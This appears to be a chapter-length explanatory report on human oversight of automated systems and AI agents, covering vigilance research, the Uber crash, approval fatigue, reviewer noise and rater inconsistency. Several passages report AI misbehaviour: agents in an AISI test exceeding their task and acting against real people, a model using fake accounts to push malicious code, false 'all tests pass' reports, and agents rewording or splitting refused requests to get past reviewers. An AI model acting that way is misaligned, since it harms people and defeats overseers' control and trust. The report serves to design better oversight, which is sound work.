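Rarity makes people miss hazards even when they haven't been watching for long. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to search for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one picture in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely found anything gave up each search sooner.

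Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that people had seen many of the rare targets they missed and had pressed "no" out of habit. When people could correct their previous answer, most of the extra misses caused by rarity disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) also let people correct their answers, but used more realistic luggage images, and people still missed many rare targets. An undo button is therefore worth having, but it does not solve the problem.

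Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists read the same cases as a separate set, half of which showed cancer, they missed 12%. The settings also differed, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

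If one alert in 106 is real, hazards are about as rare for the person reviewing alerts as targets were for Wolfe's participants when they missed 30% of them. If she missed as many, a monitor that flags 95% of hazards and its reviewer would together catch at most 0.95 × 0.70, or about 67%. Reading alerts differs from searching pictures, so her miss rate may be different. Still, cutting false alarms would save her time and make real hazards less rare among the alerts she reads. Planted test events also raise the share of alerts that show a hazard.

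### Why reliable machines get less attention

Most overseers have other work to do while they watch. Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) gave 24 people three tasks from a simulated cockpit: keeping a moving target centered, managing the fuel, and watching engine gauges for faults that an automatic system was supposed to correct. The system sometimes failed, and the person then had to step in.

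The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either 87.5% or 56.25%, and switched between these levels every ten minutes for others. People caught about 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but only about 33% when it was constant. A separate group, whose only task was to watch the gauges, caught nearly all of the failures.

Parasuraman and colleagues called the lapse complacency. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missing a failure does not prove that the operator watched too little. An operator with three tasks should check less often on the one that rarely needs attention, and even a perfect schedule of checks will miss some events. Their objection affects who is to blame more than what the company should do. If sensible operators miss failures because they are busy, the company has to give them less to do or add an alarm.

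Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo (2007) found that people monitored a more reliable system less well than a less reliable one. Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments and found that as automation took over more of a task, people performed better and had less work while it functioned, but did worse when it failed. Their performance during failures suffered most once the automation went beyond analyzing information and began to recommend or choose actions.

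Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning (2020) did not find this trade-off among licensed operators in realistic simulations of nuclear power plants, and questioned whether laboratory results apply to such complex work. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the plant studies were not a proper test of the effect. Trained crews may well resist the trade-off better than students at a simplified cockpit. But many people who supervise AI agents have no training in supervision, so they are more like the students.

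### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if needed. The NTSB's 2019 report established the timing of events.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car detects Herzberg. Its software labels her a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object at different moments, but never a pedestrian. |
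| 1.2 | The software recognizes that a collision is imminent and holds off braking for one second. |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the car begins to slow down. |
| 0.02 | The operator takes hold of the steering wheel. |

The operator was looking down for most of the six seconds before the impact and looked up about a second before it. The NTSB concluded that she was watching a television show on her phone, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

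Uber had added the one-second pause because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. It relied on the operator to cover that second but did not alert her until the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. The car had given no alert in the 5.4 seconds before that. Drivers usually need seconds to take over, so the alert was useless, and only a person already watching the road could have helped.

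The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for not adequately protecting against complacency in operators whose job was to watch a car that usually drove itself. It's impossible to tell from one crash how much the car's reliability contributed to the distraction, since people also use phones in ordinary cars. But a camera had recorded the operators at work, and Uber could have discovered the habit before anyone died if it hadn't so rarely reviewed the video.

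### Why a second watcher may add little

Uber cut the staff in each test car from two people to one some months before the crash, and went back to two afterwards. If two watchers each catch 70% of hazards and their misses are independent, together they catch 91% (1 − 0.3 × 0.3).

The calculation fails if people watch less carefully because someone else is watching too, which psychologists call social loafing. If each person's catch rate falls from 70% to 50%, the pair catches 75% of hazards, only slightly more than one person working alone. If it falls to 45%, the pair catches about 70%, no more than one person would alone.

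Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues (2000) compared individuals with two-person crews in a flight simulator whose automated aids sometimes missed events or gave wrong advice. The crews made about as many errors as the individuals and were just as prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence. The participants were students, but a later study by the same group found no advantage for crews of professional pilots either.

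Dietlind Cymek (2018) found that people checked an automated system less often when they believed a partner was checking it too. The partner can also be a machine. Cymek, Anna Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 people search images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half received boards that a robot had already inspected. Late in the session, the robot missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of them, compared with 3.3 for people working after the robot. Both groups spent about the same time on the images, so the second group seems to have looked without concentrating. The experiment was small, but it suggests that human reviewers may miss more when a company has an AI review the work first.

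Two watchers are more useful when each must commit to a judgment before seeing the other's. Many European breast-screening programs have two radiologists read each mammogram for this reason. In a test car, the company can give the two people different jobs, such as watching the road and watching the software's display, so that neither can assume the other has seen a hazard.

### Approving one prompt after another

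A coding agent can ask permission before each command and wait for its user to respond, but the user may still overlook a rare harmful command. In its 2026 announcement of an automatic approval mode for Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic wrote that users approved 93% of permission prompts. This does not prove that users were careless, because careful users would approve even more if 99% of the commands were harmless. But someone who approves about 13 prompts for every one they reject is in much the same position as someone searching luggage for a rare tool.

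Mitchell and colleagues call the result approval fatigue. They describe shortcuts that experienced developers take to keep up, such as trusting that an agent will do what its plan says, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. The agent's user is also a poor overseer in one respect, because she wants the task finished and each refusal delays it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that someone who does not benefit from approval should oversee consequential work.

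They also expect supervisors' skills to fade, as Bainbridge did. The best evidence comes from outside software. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system to help doctors spot precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations without the system, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed.

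Careless approval can also influence later versions of the agent, because developers often use approvals and ratings to train or evaluate models. Mitchell and colleagues argue that if tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favor agents that write confident summaries that are easy to skim but uninformative. This is plausible, but their position paper contains no new data showing that it has happened.

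They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorize actions partway through a long plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses. This reply is reasonable about novices. Anthropic has published some data on whether experienced users adapt.

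### Interrupting less often, at better moments

Anthropic compared Claude Code users by experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval prompts in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also stepped in more often while the agent was working. They interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

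The company concludes that these users still supervise, but by watching for signs of trouble instead of approving each step. On this view, good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more skeptical reading of the same data, observing that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Both readings fit, since the intervention rate nearly doubled but rose by only four percentage points.

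We can't tell from the figures whether the interruptions came at the right moments. When Claude classified 500,000 interruptions by reason, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who no longer get approval prompts also have to interrupt to raise objections they would once have raised by refusing a prompt. People who reached 750 sessions within about five months were heavy users, who may have supervised differently from the start.

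Even without these data, there is a case for interrupting overseers less often. Suppose an overseer who gets 400 prompts a day notices 20% of the hazardous ones, but would notice 80% if she got only ten prompts. A filter that chooses the ten would then increase the share of hazards she catches as long as it shows her more than a quarter of them, because 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20. If it shows her 90% of the hazards, she catches 72% instead of 20%. If it selects only cases where the agent is unsure, and the agent is confidently wrong in five out of six hazardous cases, she sees one hazard in six and catches about 13%.

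Companies also have a financial motive to ask for human input less often. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for it. A company in a hurry may remove the prompts without building an adequate filter to replace them. Anthropic's customers already seem to involve humans less in harder tasks. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

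Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to use an overseer's attention well. The company decides in advance which actions need approval, and software checks whatever requires no judgment. The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all its changes at once, so the reviewer can see how they fit together. For the most consequential decisions, the reviewer writes down her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Breaks and rotation limit fatigue, as they did for Mackworth's watchers. These measures come from research on other kinds of automation, and few people have tested them on agents.

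The company should also have someone review a small random sample of the actions the filter let through, including those the agent was fully confident about. The sample will rarely catch a one-off disaster. But if the same kind of mistake keeps turning up, the company learns that its filter misses it and can add a rule for it.

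## Choosing overseers who can recognize the hazard

Even when a filter shows an alert overseer the action that needs review, she may not notice the problem. Suppose an AI agent rewrites the program that calculates what each gym member owes. The new program runs, passes its automatic checks and produces plausible totals, but it ignores refunds. The gym's manager reads the results carefully and approves the program.

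### Three kinds of competence

To stop a fault like this, an overseer needs enough domain knowledge to know what the right result would be, in this case that a refund reduces what a member owes. She also needs to know how such systems tend to fail. For example, code can pass its checks and still mishandle a case the checks leave out. Finally, she needs the authority to stop or reverse the result and a working way to do it.

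The manager has domain knowledge and authority, and she would not forget a refund if she did the accounts herself. But most members have had no refund, so nearly every total she looks at is correct, and nothing prompts her to look up a member who has had one. Checking those correct totals more closely would not help her find the error.

A person can also recognize the hazard but lack the means to stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a catalog of failures between people and AI agents, includes cases in which the companion chatbot Replika continued making sexual advances after users rejected them. In high-risk uses such as recruitment, the EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to disregard, override or reverse an output. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a guide to complying with the act, includes a question for companies about whether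 overseers can correct the system whenever they find an error or only in predefined exceptional cases.

### Defects that looked fine

The refund fault is one of six that Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted in code for *Looks Fine to Me* to see whether people would find them. The 36 participants all knew at least the basics of the programming language Python, and each supervised a coding agent through six short tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a "silent" fault that the checks missed.

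The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Before handing over the code, participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome.

| The code should | Silent defect | What would reveal it | Fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes | Also merges back-to-back classes | One class that starts as another ends | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
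| List who attended each class | Drops members from later classes | One member in two classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Show each machine's status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | Readings in the wrong order | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Build a waiting list | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Separates "HIIT" from "hiit" | The same tag in capitals and lower case | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
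| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75%, while average confidence stayed close to 4 out of 5. Participants were more confident about the overlapping classes, where one in twelve found the defect, than about the tags, where half did. They handed over defective code 43 times, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5.

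In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but in only 40 did they examine a specific risk that the task's requirements raised. This drop of 25 cases was the largest at any step. Examining the risk produced evidence of the defect in 35 of the 40 cases, and participants recognized the defect in 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways.

Many participants reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. Even a sensible test, such as one with a canceled charge, could miss the refund fault, because the code handled cancellations correctly. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the fault, because the member should then owe nothing.

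More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A company that picks its most frequent AI users as overseers may therefore get people who are good at delegating to agents but no better than others at finding the agents' mistakes.

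The rates would not carry over to other work. The tasks were short, the researchers chose the defects, and one participant admitted making less effort because little was at stake. The mismatch between confidence and success matters more, because a company would learn very little by asking its overseers how sure they are. Asking how thoroughly they checked might be more useful. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost one point more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect.

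### Shortcuts among experienced developers

Skilled programmers also work outside their expertise. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, most of whom had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers described four shortcuts for reviewing an agent's work. They judged it by its plan, trusted code that passed its tests, skimmed the output for anything odd, and deferred to the agent on subjects they did not know. They therefore trusted the agent most where they were least able to check its work. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but added, "I'm not a judge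 of Go". Like the gym manager, the developer was attentive but could not tell good from bad.

Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when the answers agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the answers are correct, but similar models may make the same mistake.

Before the agent started, the developers also used their knowledge of failures. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Others split the work into small pieces that they could test separately, because they had learned that agents fill gaps in a large task with inconsistent decisions.

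Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. That is reasonable for a prototype, but one developer who worked on larger systems approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. The interviews show what developers say they do, but not how many faults they missed.

### Watching an agent on manipulative web pages

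Most people who use AI agents are not programmers. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied 22 people on websites with "dark patterns", designs that manipulate visitors into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box to share personal data or a condition buried in the terms of service. Each person did eight tasks alone. For eight others, they watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, and could pause the recording or reject the agent's actions.

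People avoided more of the manipulation when they supervised the agent than when they did the tasks alone. Of the 16 types of dark pattern, they did better on ten, equally well on four and worse on two. The average avoidance rate across the types rose from 72% to 85%. But they noticed less of the manipulation, reporting that they saw none in 66% of the supervised tasks, compared with 59% of those they did alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent selected and missed the manipulation around it.

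They did better partly because they often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. A person can do this without understanding the hazard. Operator's caution may also have helped, since the researchers had chosen it as the most cautious of the agents they tested.

Stopping an agent only when it does something surprising fails when the hazard is familiar. Supervisors avoided only 25% of forced registrations, where a site requires an account to continue, and 33% of the conditions hidden in long terms. Participants had seen such demands on other websites and accepted them as normal. It is also easier to reject a recorded agent than a live one that is halfway through a booking the user needs.

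### Green's case against mandatory oversight

If overseers so often approve faulty work, a law that requires oversight could do harm by making a bad system look safe. Green (2021) makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, after surveying 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen emphasize human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

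Green first argues that people generally cannot do what these policies expect. People follow bad recommendations and override good ones. Explaining how an algorithm reached its answer can make people trust the algorithm more even when the answer is wrong, and training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

Building on his first claim, Green argues that once a policy promises that a person will catch the errors, officials have less reason to ask whether the algorithm is good enough to use. If it does harm, they can blame the person. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the system's suppliers blamed the investigation. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and Green holds him and the suppliers responsible for using it at all.

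Green also finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a program that predicts reoffending. The court relied on judges' discretion as a safeguard and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But the score is useful only if it is allowed to change sentences, in which case it needs to be accurate.

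He would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, agrees that adding a person does not by itself improve decisions and should not be used to deflect accountability.

### Professionals who knew about the bias

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested Green's first claim on 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each participant saw twelve pairs of job or loan applicants and chose one from each pair. A third decided alone, a third had advice from an AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from one that used both and favored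 men and Germans.

The researchers told the group with the discriminatory system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. This group was still no less likely to follow its system than the group with the fair one. Without AI, participants favored women. With the fair system they favored neither gender, and with the discriminatory system they favored men.

These overseers often overrode the AI. Even when the AI's advice clearly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. However, their overrides did not remove the discrimination.

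A warning had given the participants some knowledge of the failure, and they were free to reject the advice. But they had little reason to reject it to prevent discrimination, because the researchers paid them according to how well a chosen applicant performed, and most would have earned more by always following either system. In later interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for guidance on when to override.

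That guidance is hard to write without a standard. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that an overseer should apply EU discrimination law, which depends more on context, instead of the supplier's statistical measure of fairness. A hiring manager cannot work out alone what that law requires for each applicant.

The experiment supports Green's claim that a person's presence does not guarantee protection. It does not test his claim about legitimacy, which rests on court rulings and cases like Detroit.

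### Call screeners who overrode wrong scores

Green himself mentions an exception. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that scores each case's risk from 1 to 20. A technical fault then fed the program some wrong information, often zeros in place of a family's real history, so some of the scores the workers saw were wrong.

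De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, workers sent almost 60% of cases for investigation if the true score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. The visits that followed support the workers' judgment, since more than half of the investigated families whose displayed scores were too low received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

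Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. The program marked cases with the highest risk scores for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. Workers investigated 66% of all marked cases and still investigated 57% of those marked by mistake.

The call workers were not engineers, and nothing in the study suggests they had discovered the fault. They could correct its effects because they had heard each call and could open the county's records, which were still accurate. They had also learned to make these decisions before the program existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether workers hired later, without that experience, would do as well. The study looked back at past decisions, so it cannot show which of these advantages mattered most.

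The professionals in the European experiment had no such information. The researchers deliberately gave the AI only facts that participants would also see. Apart from gender and nationality, which the fair system ignored, participants knew nothing about an applicant that the AI did not, so they could disagree with its judgment but could not check it independently. This difference suggests a narrower conclusion than Green's. Domain experts can make up for some ignorance of the technology if they have their own evidence about each case, time to look at it and permission to act on it. Green's demand for evidence before adoption still makes sense, because an agency cannot assume that its staff are in the same position as Allegheny's.

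### What managers, boards and users can do

A manager who cannot read code can still test what it does. Every case that reveals a defect in the table of silent defects can be judged by someone who knows how a gym runs. For example, a manager knows that a class ending at ten does not overlap with one starting at ten. But she isn't in the habit of trying such cases, so a programmer could give her a short list of things to test: exact boundaries, duplicates, records in the wrong order, and anything that reverses an earlier transaction. She should write down the right answer before she runs each test.

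A board of directors cannot inspect individual actions, but it controls who has authority. It can name people who may stop the system without asking permission, and protect them if a stop proves unnecessary. It should also set rules for when to stop the system, which Knight Capital lacked. The board can ask what independent information its overseers have, and reject "a human reviews it" as an answer.

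Ordinary users have authority over their own agents but little time or technical knowledge. They can stop an agent that surprises them, though some tasks will go unfinished. For hazards that look familiar, they need a fixed rule, such as never letting the agent accept terms, create an account or pay. Many of the participants who watched Operator already wanted to make decisions about money themselves.

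Training works better when people learn what they missed. Halfway through the silent-defect study, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They recognized more of the defects, though they checked no more often. Practice may explain part of the gain. One participant had also begun to suspect a trap, and that suspicion would wear off in ordinary work. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of its experiment, also recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

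Software can help by listing what a passed check did not test, as Dissanayake and colleagues suggest. The message "Passed; no refunds tested" would have shown the gym manager what to ask about.

Some faults still need a specialist. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a hiring manager judges whether the AI's assessment of each applicant is usable, a technician monitors the system's overall performance, and compliance officers investigate possible unfairness. None of them needs all the knowledge, but each has to know when to call another.

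Overseers who call a specialist only when they have doubts would miss most of the faults that look normal. If participants in the silent-defect study had called a specialist whenever their confidence was 3 or lower, they would have referred only 9 of the 43 defective programs they handed over. A company should therefore send work to specialists by type, such as every change to billing or all code in a language the reviewer does not know. The specialist also needs to see the work before release. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes a case in which an outside academic found errors in work a firm had produced with OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only after the work was published.

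## Keeping coverage and judgments consistent

Coverage has a gap if an agent releases its code on a Saturday and nobody reviews it because the billing specialist who would have spotted the missing refunds works only on weekdays. Even when the code is reviewed, judgments can vary. The specialist may approve late on a Friday what she would have refused on Tuesday, or a more lenient colleague may review it instead. More staff hours close gaps in coverage but don't make reviewers agree.

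### Hours, channels and sites that nobody watches

Suppose one reviewer is on duty for 40 of the week's 168 hours and catches 90% of the hazards that arise in that time. If hazards are equally likely at any hour and cause harm quickly, the overall catch rate is 0.9 × 40/168, or about 21%. Adding a second, independent reviewer to every shift would raise the catch rate during working hours to 99%, but the overall rate only to about 24%. Keeping one reviewer on duty at all hours would raise the overall rate to 90%.

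Oversight can also cover some locations or ways of acting but not others. A company may have cameras in only two of its three warehouses. Or it may review every command a coding agent types, but not the changes the agent can make to the same settings through a web browser.

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that its own oversight coverage was inadequate. During a cybersecurity test, AI agents with internet access went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and added real-time monitoring before it resumed most of its testing, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

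A company can look for gaps in coverage by listing every hour, channel and site with the name of the person who would see a hazard there. If an entry has no name, the company can hold risky actions until someone is on duty.

Judgments can still vary when someone is always on duty, because different people cover different shifts. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes a US court that makes bail decisions 24 hours a day, seven days a week. Full-time judges work the daytime shifts, and senior judges or judges from nearby cover nights, weekends and holidays.

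### Bias and noise

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation in judgments of the same case. Bias, by contrast, is the average error. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, which applies the book's ideas to cancer treatment, divides noise into level noise and pattern noise. Level noise is a consistent difference between people, as when one reviewer is stricter than another about everything. Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases. It includes occasion noise, in which passing influences such as fatigue make one person judge the same case differently on different days.

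For numerical judgments, the two kinds of error add up exactly:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a command will change 100 customer records, and three reviewers estimate the number at 60, 90 and 120. Their errors are −40, −10 and +20, so the average error (the bias) is −10. The mean squared error is (1,600 + 100 + 400)/3 = 700, of which 100 is the bias squared and 600 is the variance.

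If a company averages the estimates of n independent reviewers from a large pool with this bias and variance, the expected squared error is

bias² + variance/n = 100 + 600/n

The error is 700 with one reviewer, 250 with four and 124 with 25. Adding more reviewers cannot bring it below 100, because the pool as a whole tends to underestimate. *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error* makes the same point about crowds, whose average is accurate only if overestimates and underestimates balance.

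Averaging also requires people to judge separately. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony explains that if the boss gives an estimate first, everyone else drifts toward it. The estimates then look consistent, but they share the boss's error.

A team can combine yes-or-no approvals by majority vote. A vote helps when most reviewers would get the case right and hurts when most would get it wrong. In the study of silent defects, one participant in 12 fixed the fault with overlapping classes. If three independent reviewers each had that chance of finding it, a majority would find it only 2% of the time. If any one of them could block the code, they would stop it 23% of the time, but they would also reject more good code by mistake.

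Companies can measure noise with what Kahneman and Sibony call a noise audit, in which many people judge the same case independently. One investment firm gave its analysts identical information about a company, and any two valuations differed by 44% on average. The firm's leaders had not known the differences were so large. An audit of overseers could use old cases and repeat some of them weeks later to check whether each person makes the same judgment again. Nobody needs to know the right answers to run the audit, but without them it cannot detect a bias that everyone shares.

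### When a refused action can try again

Inconsistency can defeat a check even if every reviewer is good. Suppose each reviewer independently refuses a dangerous action 90% of the time, and an agent can resubmit a refused action to a new reviewer. The chance that the first ten reviewers all refuse is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so at least one approves it about 65% of the time. Seven attempts are enough to make approval more likely than not. An agent may resubmit without malice, retrying after a refusal as it would after a network error.

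How much resubmission helps depends on where the errors come from. In each row of this table, a randomly chosen reviewer has a 10% chance of approving a dangerous action on a single attempt.

| Source of the mistaken approvals | Approved within ten attempts |
|---|---|
| All reviewers share a blind spot for the same one in ten dangerous actions | 10% |
| Each reviewer independently errs one time in ten | 65% |
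| One of ten reviewers approves everything, and the action goes to each in turn | 100% |

An audit that measured only the average refusal rate would give all three teams the same score.

The remedy is to record each refusal and its reason, show both to later reviewers, and prevent any of them from approving the refused action alone. The chance of approval then stays at 10%, however often the agent tries.

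The record has to match requests for the same action even when their form changes. If it misses one resubmission in five because an agent rewords the request, splits it into steps or sends it from another account, the chance of approval within ten attempts rises to about 25%. Matching requests by their effect, such as the storage they would delete, is harder to evade than matching them by wording. Multiple accounts are a realistic worry because, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model tried to get malicious code past a real developer during an AISI test by using fake accounts to apply pressure.

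A binding record also preserves mistaken refusals, so people need a way to appeal. But if each reviewer has a 10% chance of approving a dangerous action, allowing one appeal to a second reviewer who judges the action afresh raises the chance of approval to 19%. It's safer to limit appeals to one and require new evidence that answers the original objection.

### What happens when judges override an algorithm

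Courts provide unusually good evidence of how much overseers differ, because many judges see similar cases with advice from the same algorithm. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and 37,855 bail cases between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. Judges could override it for any reason, and did so in 18% of cases. They rejected 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

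By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ended. A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. They also had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. The court assigned judges almost at random within a shift, so different judges saw similar defendants. When a judge released nearly everyone with a given score, the researchers could use the outcomes to estimate the risk for that whole group.

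Overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% chose whom to override no better than chance. The roughly 10% who did better than the algorithm had about as much experience as the other judges and overrode it about as often, in similar cases. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money troubles, which the algorithm did not use, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographics such as race.

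The weaker judges also showed occasion noise. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

In Allegheny County, by contrast, call workers often corrected wrong risk scores. They had their own evidence about each case, whereas the bail judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing of under five minutes. The algorithm was also malfunctioning, so the workers had more errors to correct.

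A company would struggle to keep only the overseers whose overrides help, because it is hard to identify them. Angelova and colleagues had about 610 cases per judge, including some 110 overrides. They could estimate the share of good judges but generally could not tell reliably which judges they were. A company whose overseers each override a system a few times a month will have even less evidence to go on.

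Some differences between a judge's decision and an algorithm's recommendation are not errors. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examined Virginia, where courts began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s. The scores for nonviolent offenders were meant to keep low-risk people out of jail or prison. They had some influence, since defendants just below the cutoff for a lenient recommendation got sentences about 23% shorter than those just above it. But judges followed fewer than half of the lenient recommendations.

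Judges were also systematically lenient toward young defendants, whom the algorithm rated as high risk because youth predicts reoffending. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, so the judges were probably pursuing a different aim rather than predicting badly. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending. Simulations in the journal version (Stevenson and Doleac 2024) showed that strictly following the algorithm would have incarcerated fewer people but lengthened sentences for the young. Whether the judges' overrides helped therefore depends on how much one values mercy for the young. A company likewise needs to decide what its overseers are supposed to protect before it counts their overrides as mistakes.

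### Training on inconsistent feedback

Developers adjust AI models toward the answers that raters prefer, so inconsistent ratings affect future actions as well as the ones under review.

Raters can disagree about whether an answer is correct. For *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026), two people marked 60 AI answers as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and they agreed on 52. Their kappa was 0.75, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement can be much lower on harder questions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reanalyzed a set of 118 pairs rated for factuality, in which raters were unanimous on only 23.

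Random disagreement among raters does limited damage when there is plenty of data. Suppose a model sometimes reports "all tests pass" after skipping some, and raters should always prefer a report that mentions the skipped tests. If each rater picks the wrong report 20% of the time at random, about 800 of 1,000 comparisons will favor the honest report, with a standard error of about 13. The training signal is weaker than it would be with perfect raters, but it still favors honest reports.

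If 70% of raters prefer the report without the admission because it reads better, the model learns the wrong preference. Collecting ten times as many ratings would only reinforce that preference, because averaging cannot remove a bias that most raters share.

Random errors may not average out for rare hazards, because there may be too few ratings. If random error makes a single comparison about deleting backups wrong 20% of the time, the majority of five comparisons is wrong about 6% of the time. Scheduling can also turn random differences between raters into systematic ones. If one lenient rater handles all the database tasks, the model learns to be lenient about databases. Rotating raters across types of task prevents this.

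Developers increasingly use AI judges to grade other models' output. These judges can be more consistent than people and still err in one direction. In the set of 60 answers, the AI judge disagreed with the final human verdict on ten, each time rejecting a correct answer, usually over different wording or units. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that 99.5% of one AI judge's errors on essays by English learners were below the human score, whereas random errors would have fallen on both sides.

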